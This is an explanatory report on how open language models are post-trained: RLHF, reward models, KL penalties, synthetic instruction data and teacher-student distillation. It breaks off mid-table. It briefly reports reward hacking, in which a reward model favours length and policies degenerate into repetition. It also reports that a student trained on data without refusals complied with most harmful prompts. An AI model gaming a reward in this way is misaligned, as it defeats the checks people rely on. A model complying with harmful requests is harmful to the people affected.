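# Preference optimisation, synthetic data and repeated fine-tuning in open language models

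## How a downloaded model becomes a useful assistant

An open language model is one whose parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, anyone can download and run. Since 2023, university groups, non-profits, small companies and hobbyists have trained such models further to make them follow instructions better or reason more reliably. Much of this work uses synthetic data, meaning training text written by a language model. Much of it also uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Many developers train in repeated rounds, sampling answers from their own model and training it on the good ones. How close this further training brings a downloaded model to the strongest closed systems depends on what the model learned in the first and most expensive stage of training, and on what later stages can change.

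### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one of them, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If x is a prompt and y an answer of T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

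$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and π for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The answer's probability is the product, 0.09, and its log-probability is the sum of the natural logarithms, about −2.4. Lambert explains in *Course Prereqs*, a set of introductory slides, that practitioners prefer the sum because a product of hundreds of small numbers can be too small for a computer to store, and because sums are easier to differentiate. Each token's logarithm is zero or negative, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones. Most training methods for open models work by raising the log-probability of some answers and, in many cases, lowering that of others.

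### From base model to instruction follower

In pretraining, a developer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable, across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The loss, the number that training reduces, is the negative log-probability of that token. The result is a base model, which has acquired a great deal of language and knowledge but has been trained only to continue text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference by giving the same question to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continues the text, and to Tülu 3 405B,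 a post-trained model built on it, which answers the question.

A well-chosen prompt gets a model part of the way to being a useful assistant. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put in front of a user's request, so that GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, would behave as if it were following instructions. The best text they found helped a good deal, but further training helped more.

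Post-training covers everything done after pretraining to shape how a model answers, reasons and uses tools. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good example answers and trains the model on them. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but computes it only on the answer's tokens, with the prompt serving as context. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote example answers, and the training set held about 13,000 prompts, far less text than a pretraining collection. Ouyang and colleagues made sixteen passes over it. Judged by the usual measure, the loss on held-out examples, the model was already overfitting after the first pass, yet human ratings of its answers kept improving, which suggests that this loss is only a loose guide to what people like.

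SFT also has a more basic limit. Somebody has to write a good answer to every prompt, and the model can't learn from examples of bad answers. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and the next stage takes advantage of this.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Preference data record such judgements. The simplest unit is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels are relative. Lambert notes in the preference data chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the rejected one, and that the two may both be right or both wrong.

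The older way to use these data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and InstructGPT is its standard example. After SFT, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give thirty-six. The team then fitted a reward model to them. This is a language model whose final layer puts out a single number r(x, y), a score for answer y to prompt x, in place of next-token probabilities. A simple formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

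$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%. Training widens the lead of preferred answers by lowering the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all comparisons, where y_w is the answer people preferred and y_l is the other answer. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

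In the last stage, the SFT model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, without human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without safeguards, this goes wrong because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement and gives some useless answers high scores. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) describe this problem in *Efficient RLHF*, where they used questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The most upvoted answers there were longer on average, so a reward model could do well mostly by favouring length, and during PPO their models often began to repeat themselves.

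The standard protection is to charge the model for moving away from its starting point. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the answers the new model gives, how much more probable they have become than they were under the old one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

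The KL divergence is zero when the new and old models agree exactly and positive otherwise. If a prompt has only two possible answers, and the old model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the new one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping the roles of the two models gives about 0.51, so the order matters. No computer could sum over every possible answer to a real prompt, so developers estimate the divergence from answers that the new model has just sampled. RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence. A large β keeps the model close to the frozen copy π_ref, here the SFT model, while a small β lets it move further away to increase the reward.

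The results made RLHF famous. Labellers preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, which has the same size and architecture, 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a good prompt. The labellers even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers and mostly asked for open-ended writing, and the labellers judged how well an answer served the request, so their preference for the smaller model doesn't show that it contained more knowledge. RLHF lowered scores on several public tests of reading and translation, and the team had to mix pretraining text back into the training data to limit the damage.

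### What this cost a small group

Few outsiders could copy the recipe, first because human judgement was expensive. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a judgement by a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o costs under a cent. At those rates, one comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 reward-model prompts would cost between $33,000 and $330,000 with people, and less than $330 with a model. Real contracts cost more, since teams buy data in weekly batches and expect to discard much of the early data. In a chapter on preference data, Lambert puts a smaller contract at about half a million dollars. He also notes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so a newcomer could not reuse someone else's.

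Human preference labels are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even with detailed instructions. A model's judgements are cheaper and more consistent, but its errors are systematic, and training can build them into the student. On some tasks, replacing human feedback with AI feedback seems to do no harm. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) cites an experiment at Google in which a model trained on AI feedback won 53% of comparisons on summarisation against one trained on human feedback, and 50% on helpful dialogue. The evidence is less clear beyond chat and summaries. Lambert reports that later studies got the best results by sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to a model, and that leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as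 a commercial advantage.

The other obstacle was memory. PPO in its common form keeps four models loaded at once. The model itself and a "critic", which predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, change during training, while the reference copy and the reward model stay frozen. Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because the optimiser stores several extra numbers for each parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Srivastava and Aggarwal put SFT at about 126 gigabytes and PPO at about 280, excluding the intermediate results of the computation. The PPO figure matches the total for two trained models at 126 gigabytes each and two frozen ones at 14 each. Santacroce and colleagues included intermediate results and estimated that PPO on Llama 7B would need 220 gigabytes with one example at a time. Their processors had 80 gigabytes each, and they judged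 full PPO too resource-intensive to run even for comparison. Training only a small set of added parameters, a technique known as LoRA, reduced the requirement to 68 gigabytes. But in their tests, with GPT-4 as the judge, plain LoRA-based PPO beat SFT by only about two percentage points in average win rate, while a more elaborate design of their own gained about seven.

So a small group faced high costs and a fragile procedure, for a modest gain if things went well. Many decided that SFT was enough. The combination of cheap AI judgements and direct preference optimisation (DPO) changed their minds. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

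### Open weights, full openness and community developers

Open models differ in how much their developers publish. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer publishes anything else. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's models and the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. As Krywko (2026) notes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, outsiders can host and modify such models, whereas nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do so with the weights of GPT or Claude. But outsiders cannot see the data and code used to train a model from the weights alone. Fully open models also come with their training data and code, so others can study or repeat each step. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Marin as developers of fully open models, and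 places NVIDIA's Nemotron models in between because NVIDIA publishes much but not all of their data.

In news reports, "open source" usually means open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable releases with the formal definition of open source and found that none included the account of training data that the definition requires. Licences also differ. DeepSeek lets people do almost anything with its models, while Moonshot asks companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes a threshold.

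In this report, community developers are the people and organisations that post-train these models with far less computing power than the leading laboratories. They include Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts most of the models and datasets in circulation and also trains small models of its own. OpenThoughts is a collaboration that publishes data for training reasoning models, and Nous Research is a small company known for its fine-tuned versions of other developers' models. The group also includes many academics and individuals with a few rented processors. Their resources vary, but none has a post-training team close to the size of Meta's, which had roughly 200 people in late 2024.

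### Two capability gaps

Claims that open models are catching up, or falling behind, often run together two separate distances.

The community gap is the distance between a community fine-tune and the best models of any kind. In November 2024, Ai2 post-trained Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models with its own recipe. According to Lambert's announcement, *Tülu 3* (2024), the resulting models with 8 and 70 billion parameters outperformed Meta's own post-trained versions. This was a fair comparison of the two recipes because both started from the same base models, but it didn't show how far either was from the frontier. For that, the announcement used a modest standard, the original GPT-4, which it said anyone could match on tasks they cared about by applying the recipe to Llama 3.1. By then OpenAI had moved on to o1, a new kind of model trained to reason at length, so the distance between Tülu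 3 and o1 is an example of the community gap.

The other is between open-weight models from well-funded laboratories and closed models. Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes it as the largest open model in the world. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares it with the leading closed models, but the companies compared all pretrain their own models at great expense, so the comparison shows very little about what a group with a small budget can do.

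The two distances also change for different reasons. A community group that replaces Llama 3.1 with a newer base model will probably see its scores rise even if it keeps the same recipe. Anyone who looked only at the scores would credit the recipe with an improvement that came from a laboratory's pretraining.

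## Synthetic instruction data: how it is made and what makes it good

Open projects now fine-tune on around a hundred times as many examples as OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and nearly all of the answers are written by a language model instead of contractors. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the teacher, the model trained on them the student, and the process distillation. The prompts may come from people or from a model. Generating this text is easy, but it is harder to find out which of it improves the student, and developers have mostly done so by trial and error.

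### One prompt through the pipeline

Most projects follow roughly the same steps. The example below is invented, but its settings are the ones Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues used for Python problems when they trained Ai2's fully open Olmo 3 models to reason (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

The team first collects prompts from public datasets. Suppose one prompt asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or nothing if there isn't one. The team sends it to a teacher model, here Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, which writes up to 16 answers. The answers differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. Each answer starts with a long reasoning trace, in which the model works through the problem, and ends with the code.

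To verify the answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes test cases, and a program runs every answer against them. One test might supply the list 5, 5, 3, for which the correct output is 3. An answer that sorts the list and takes the second entry returns 5 and is discarded. Further filters remove traces with unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition, unclear licences or mentions of other developers, since a student trained on such mentions might tell users that Alibaba made it. If 11 of the 16 answers pass the tests and one of their traces names Alibaba, 10 are left.

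The same question can appear in several source datasets, so Ettinger and colleagues then limit repeats, keeping at most 16 copies of a code prompt, each with a different answer. They also remove examples that overlap with the benchmarks they later use, because a student model trained on a test question can score well on it without being more capable. Their program splits each test question into overlapping runs of eight tokens. A question of 27 tokens has 20 such runs, and if at least 10 of them occur in a training example, the program removes the example.

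Finally, the team combines the surviving answers with about 467,000 Python examples and with maths, science, chat and safety material, then trains the student on the whole mix twice. To choose the mix, the team started from 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 of one other kind at a time. Almost every addition raised the score on some test, but several lowered scores on others. For example, adding prompts with precise formatting demands raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 35.4 to 25.0.

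### Where the prompts come from

In early projects, prompts were scarce. For *Self-Instruct* (2022), Yizhong Wang and colleagues started with 175 hand-written tasks. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, asked it for new ones, and discarded any that closely resembled an existing one. GPT-3 also wrote the answers. Training GPT-3 on the resulting set of about 52,000 instructions raised its score on a collection of unfamiliar tasks by 33 percentage points. Because GPT-3 had generated its own training data, the gain can't have come from a stronger model's knowledge.

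In March 2023 a Stanford group repeated the procedure with a better teacher model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and produced the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them cost under $100 more. Many groups could afford this, and many copied the method. The next section discusses whether the student models acquired the teacher's abilities or mainly its style.

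Alpaca's prompts were mostly short and easy. Can Xu and colleagues introduced Evol-Instruct in 2023 with their WizardLM models. In this method, a model rewrites each prompt over several rounds, for example by adding a constraint or another reasoning step. The Python prompt above might become a request for the second-largest number in a stream of data too long to store. Persona prompts are used to increase variety instead. A model asked to write a maths problem from a nurse's point of view will write a different one from a bricklayer's. In 2024, researchers at Tencent assembled a billion short descriptions of people for this purpose. Ai2 used personas for Tülu 3 and again for Olmo 3.

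Magpie, from Zhangchen Xu and colleagues (2024), needs no starting prompts. Chat models learn from text in which a special marker opens the user's turn. Given only this marker, a model writes a plausible user request, which it then answers. The team generated about 4 million such exchanges with Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models and kept 300,000. In some tests, a Llama 3 8B base model trained on the 300,000 performed about as well as Meta's post-trained version.

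Model-written prompts are not obviously worse than human-written ones. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared 62 sources of maths, code and science questions. In maths, the best set of model-written questions led to an average score of 58.8, and the best human-written set led to 58.5. Both kinds included good and bad sources, and the choice of source made a large difference.

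### What the large reasoning datasets check

That comparison was the first step in building OpenThoughts 3, a public dataset of 1.2 million reasoning examples. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, usually changing one step of the pipeline at a time. For each, they made 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests. The best and worst sources of code questions were 17.2 points apart. Using the two best sources of code questions instead of sixteen raised the score by about five points, so quality mattered more than variety. In maths and code, keeping only hard questions raised scores by roughly four to six points compared with choosing questions at random. GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of code questions, while for maths and science the team kept questions to which a model wrote long answers.

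Checking the answers made surprisingly little difference. In maths, training on a random half of the answers gave an average score of 41.6, while training on a selection that a GPT model had judged correct gave 40.0. None of the other filters, in any subject, clearly beat using all the answers. A plausible reason is that checking removes hard questions along with wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher in most of these experiments, solved over 75% of the maths questions that GPT-4o-mini rated easiest but under 57% of the hardest. The effect of checking may also depend on the student's size. On the project's first dataset, it lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1 to 64.5.

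Guha and colleagues therefore left out answer checking and used 16 answers to each question. The finished set has 850,000 maths, 250,000 code and 100,000 science examples. Their 7-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 55.3% over twelve tests, 12.4 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-distilled model of the same size.

Trace length mattered much more than correctness. When the team removed passages of self-reflection, which they located by phrases such as "but wait", the average trace shrank from 11,600 tokens to about 300, and the student's average score on four tests fell from 51.4 to 26.3. Because this edit removed about 97% of the text, the drop is weak evidence about the effect of self-reflection in particular. Leaving traces whole but dropping all those over 2,048 tokens lowered the average score to 34.2, although that also left fewer examples.

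The training set contained no examples of refusing dangerous requests. After training on it, the student fully complied with 55.5% of harmful prompts, up from 14.5% before.

The Olmo 3 reasoning set is larger and covers more than reasoning. The version for the 7-billion-parameter model has 2,268,468 examples, including about 90,000 on safety. How carefully Ettinger and colleagues checked an answer depended on its subject:

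- **Maths.** About 753,000 examples come from OpenThoughts 3, and for these the team checked only that the answer was complete. QwQ-32B rewrote unfinished answers with a limit of 32,000 tokens in place of the original 16,000, and the team dropped those that still did not finish. A further 105,000 come from the verified part of another public collection, SYNTHETIC-2.
- **Code.** The 467,000 Python answers had to pass the tests that GPT-4.1 wrote. A test can be wrong or miss an error, so passing is good evidence and no guarantee.
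- **Instruction following.** Each of about 359,000 prompts carries constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, and the team kept only answers that met them.

Nearly nine in ten of the maths answers were added without being checked for correctness. Given what Guha and colleagues found, this was a reasonable shortcut. Chat has no such checking programs, so the team relied on DeepSeek-R1's answers and general filters.

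### OpenThoughts-Agent: data for models that act

In June 2026 the OpenThoughts project extended this approach to agents, models that carry out a task by issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. A training example for an agent pairs a task description with a trajectory, the full record of a teacher's attempt. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 controlled experiments on how to collect such examples. In each experiment, Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 10,000 trajectories that were generated for it, usually with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-4.7 as the teacher.

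They tested each student on three benchmarks: a 100-task sample of SWE-Bench Verified, where the agent must fix real bugs in Python projects; Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks from several fields; and an easier 100-task stand-in for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores varied far more on SWE-Bench than on Terminal-Bench, so a plain average would mostly have reflected SWE-Bench. The team instead standardised the scores on each benchmark, subtracting the mean over all options and dividing by the standard deviation, and ranked the options by the average of their three standardised scores.

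Task source had the largest effect of any step. Of the 95 sources, the best was SWE-Smith, a collection of artificial bugs in real software, which brought the student to 32.3% on SWE-Bench but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench. Questions from SuperUser, a forum for computer users, gave 13.3% and 10.9%. The worst source gave 0.0% and 0.4%. The leading sources raised scores on different benchmarks, so some mixing helped here. Four sources together averaged 18.2% across the three benchmarks, compared with 16.7% for SWE-Smith alone, but with 32 sources the average fell to 15.0%.

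Having a model rewrite the tasks to make them harder, as Evol-Instruct does, brought no reliable gain at this size. Selecting tasks worked better. The 10,000 tasks with the longest GPT-5 responses gave an average of 17.4%, about three points above a random selection. Raoof and colleagues read response length as a sign of difficulty, but the tasks with the shortest responses also beat the random selection, with 16.0%, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

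Filtering by number of turns gave a clearer result. A turn is one step in which the agent acts and sees what happened. Removing trajectories with fewer than five turns gave an average of 19.9%, the best of the filters the team tried. Because longer trajectories contain more text, the team also compared two sets of about 145 million tokens each. The set with at least five turns had 9,859 trajectories and averaged 18.0%, while a random set of 14,470 averaged 14.5%. Longer teacher trajectories therefore seem to help even when the amount of text is the same.

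To go from 10,000 examples to 100,000, the team first had the teacher attempt the same tasks more often. This stopped helping at about 31,600 examples. From there to 100,000, the SWE-Bench score rose by three points and the Terminal-Bench score fell by two, both within the margin of error. The team suspected they had too few different tasks. One of the four sources, a forum about the Tezos cryptocurrency, supplied only 997 tasks, so getting a quarter of the 100,000 examples from it would require about 25 attempts at each task. Adding sources did not reliably help, since eight did about as well as four and sixteen did worse.

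The successful approach was to have a model reword the 997 Tezos tasks into more than 21,000 versions, without adding new underlying problems. With these included, increasing the training set from 31,600 to 100,000 examples raised a Qwen3-32B student's score by 7.7 points to 55.7% on the SWE-Bench sample and by 5.0 points to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench. Another 100,000-example set from the same four sources had given 45.3% and 21.7%. The same kind of rewording had not helped at 10,000 examples, perhaps because few tasks had come up often enough for repetition to matter. The final recipe also assigned more attempts to tasks that got long responses from a small GPT-5 model, so rewording may not explain all of the improvement.

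The resulting 32-billion-parameter model averaged 44.8% over seven agent benchmarks, five of which the team had kept out of its experiments. The best earlier model with open data and the same base, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-32B, averaged 40.9% after training on 264,000 examples. Qwen3-32B, the base for both, averaged 22.8%. The new model led NVIDIA's by 12 points on the full SWE-Bench Verified and by one point on Terminal-Bench, but trailed it by 15 points on a benchmark of medical record-keeping. Raoof and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a smaller model, which is covered later with complete recipes.

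### Why the best model can be a poor teacher

The strongest model does not always write the best training examples. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers, and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest of them on these benchmarks, produced the weakest student.

| Teacher | Student on SWE-Bench sample (%) | Student on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | Average of three benchmarks (%) | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
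| GLM-4.7 | 28.0 | 8.6 | 18.2 | +0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 8.2 | 18.6 | +0.66 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 18.3 | +0.66 |
| GLM-4.6 | 26.0 | 6.4 | 16.5 | +0.08 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 3.8 | 11.9 | −1.47 |

The top of this ranking means little, because GLM-4.7 comes first on the standardised score but Kimi K2.5 comes first on the plain average. The team had also chosen its task mix using GLM-4.7's trajectories, which may have given that model a small advantage. GPT-5.3-Codex's last place is much harder to attribute to chance.

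OpenThoughts 3 had also suggested a year earlier, with less dramatic results, that a stronger model is not always a better teacher. Guha and colleagues compared three teachers, and QwQ-32B beat DeepSeek-R1 by 1.9 points with code questions and by 2.6 with maths questions. They describe R1 as the stronger model, but it led by only 65.3% to 64.2% over twelve tests, and QwQ-32B scored higher on several of the maths tests. R1 also finished second of the three teachers. The third, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, is a more striking case. It outscored both rivals on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, yet the student trained on its maths examples averaged 49.0 on maths tests, against 71.6 for QwQ-32B's student. Its results with code were very poor because of formatting. The model often left out the marks that set code apart from ordinary text, a student trained on its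 answers would pick up the same habit, and the scoring program counted such answers as wrong.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, which paired 11 teachers with five students. Every teacher answered the same 5,000 maths problems three times, and each student trained separately on each set of answers. The table shows five of the teachers and two of the students.

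| Teacher | Teacher's own maths score | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Llama 3.1 8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 91.1 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 40.7 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 51.8 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 52.0 | 27.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72.7 | 35.2 | 14.5 |

A teacher with 4 billion parameters did at least as well as one more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B was a poor teacher for all five students, even though it solved more problems than QwQ-32B. Four of the five students were Qwen models, but the Qwen teachers also did well with Llama, so belonging to the same family does not fully explain their results.

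The usual explanation is that a student does better with text that resembles what it would write itself, and that small differences can add up over a long trace. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains that during training the student always sees the teacher's previous steps. When it later works alone, it has to continue from its own steps, and every departure from the teacher's style takes it further from anything it trained on. If a student had a 99.9% chance of avoiding a departure at each token, it would get through 1,000 tokens without one only about 37% of the time. Even a correct solution can be one that a particular student cannot continue. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes measuring this directly by giving the student the first part of a correct solution, letting it finish, and counting how often it succeeds.

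Two experiments support the idea. *TraceForge* (2026) kept questions and final answers fixed and replaced the teacher's traces with traces in a style familiar to the student, which raised scores by 3.7 and 7.1 points in two comparisons. This is good evidence that style itself matters, though the gains are modest compared with some of the differences between teachers. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) had candidate teachers reword the same problems and measured the probability the student assigned to each wording. The teachers whose wordings were most probable trained the best students.

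But familiarity can't be all there is to it, because a student has nothing to learn from text it would have written anyway. Yang and colleagues found that the most probable traces were often not the best. Their measure combines two quantities. The surprisal of a token is its negative log-probability under the student, and its rank is its place in the student's list of candidates, with 1 for the most probable. For a whole trace, the rank-surprisal ratio is

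$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log p_\theta(t_k \mid t_{<k})}$$

and lower values are better. Consider single tokens. One with a probability of 0.9 and rank 1 has a ratio of about 9.5, because it holds almost no surprise. One with a probability of 0.001 and rank 50 has a ratio of about 7.2, because it is far down the list. A token with a probability of 0.1 that is still the student's second choice gets about 0.9. The measure thus favours steps that the student would seldom take but already half expects. Across the 11 teachers, its rank correlation with the students' results averaged 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a score that combines the diversity of a teacher's answers with their fit to the student. This predicted results on maths better than the teacher's own ability did.

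*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) appears to contradict these findings. It recommends training on the answers in which teacher and student differ most, and reports gains from this. However, it chooses among several answers from one teacher, whereas the other studies mostly compare teachers. Once a teacher's style suits the student, it may well be best to pick the answers with the most new content. That would fit the ratio that Yang and colleagues propose, but none of these studies has compared the two selection rules in both settings.

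Familiarity is a plausible explanation for the GPT-5.3-Codex result, but it is unproven because most of the evidence for it comes from maths. There are at least two other possible explanations. OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning of its closed models, so a student may see the commands but little of the reasoning behind them. A very capable agent may also finish tasks in fewer turns, and Qwen3-8B learned least from short trajectories. Comparing the five teachers on trajectories of equal length, with the reasoning removed from all of them, would help separate these explanations.

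A group choosing a teacher has good reason to try several on the student it plans to train. Each of the 10,000-example runs in OpenThoughts-Agent took 160 hours of processor time, so a trial of five teachers would need 800 hours, not counting data generation. A measure such as the rank-surprisal ratio requires only a small sample from each teacher and no training, so it is a sensible way to shorten the list first.

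## Does imitating a stronger model transfer ability or only style?

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers may learn the teacher's format and tone, its way of working through problems, or its knowledge. Any of these can transfer without the others, and much of the disagreement about distillation comes from researchers measuring one and drawing conclusions about another.

Format and tone are the easiest things to copy from a stronger model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and a student model trained on its answers how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Both replies opened with an overview, listed some differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's reply was mostly correct, but the student's was wrong almost throughout. Its errors included the claim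 that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic.

The steps between question and answer show how a model works on a problem. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) includes its student model's solution to a problem from the 2024 AIME. Two players take turns removing one or four counters from a stack, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The task is to count the stack sizes up to 2024 for which the second player can force a win. The student worked through small cases, found that the second player wins with 2, 5, 7, 10 and 12 counters, guessed the rule (a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 5) and counted 809 such sizes. Trying small cases and looking for a pattern requires few facts, and a model can do it on very different problems.

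Careful reasoning cannot replace missing knowledge. One question in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, is who sang "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire" in the film *High Society*. A model that never learned the answer, Frank Sinatra, cannot work it out.

### The sceptical argument of 2023

In early 2023 many people thought that cheap imitation had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. The developers of Vicuna, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. Two papers from May of that year supplied the material for a sceptical reply, which runs roughly as follows:

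1. Pretraining gives a model nearly all of its knowledge and ability.
2. Fine-tuning mainly teaches the model what format to answer in, so a small set of examples is enough.
3. People who compare answers reward good format, so an imitation seems closer to its teacher than it is.
4. On tests of specific abilities, most of the gap between student and teacher remains.

If all this is right, open models will improve through better base models, and further imitation is largely wasted effort.

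Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called the claims about pretraining and format the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples and named the resulting model LIMA. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and that of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA 65B trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples.

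People wrote LIMA's training answers, so its result is about fine-tuning in general and is weak evidence about imitating a stronger model. The result also measures preferences, and raters still preferred GPT-4's answers outright 57% of the time. Preferences on open-ended prompts don't reliably show where a model's knowledge came from, for the reason Gudibande and colleagues demonstrated.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, collected from public websites and chat servers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The students had certainly learned the style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the student 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. On Natural Questions, where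 ChatGPT scored 31, the picture was different:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation lowered the scores and didn't improve results on a wide-ranging exam or a coding test. Adding more conversations didn't help, but using a larger base model did. Targeted imitation closed about a third of the gap with ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two-thirds for the larger one.

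However, this knowledge test partly measured format, because the scoring program looked for an exact match with a short reference answer. A student model trained to write conversational paragraphs would lose points even when its answer contained the right fact. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. Learning the format may also explain the gain from targeted training, since 6,000 questions can have covered only a small part of what the test covers.

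The argument also reflects the models available at the time. The student models were weak by later standards, and ChatGPT's answers showed little reasoning for them to learn from.

### What changed with reasoning traces

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller "student" models trained on its output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company made the students by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models in two or three passes over 800,000 examples generated with R1, and used no reinforcement learning on them. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the four Qwen students. MATH-500 contains competition problems, mostly easier than those in the AIME, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 doctoral-level science questions.

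| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
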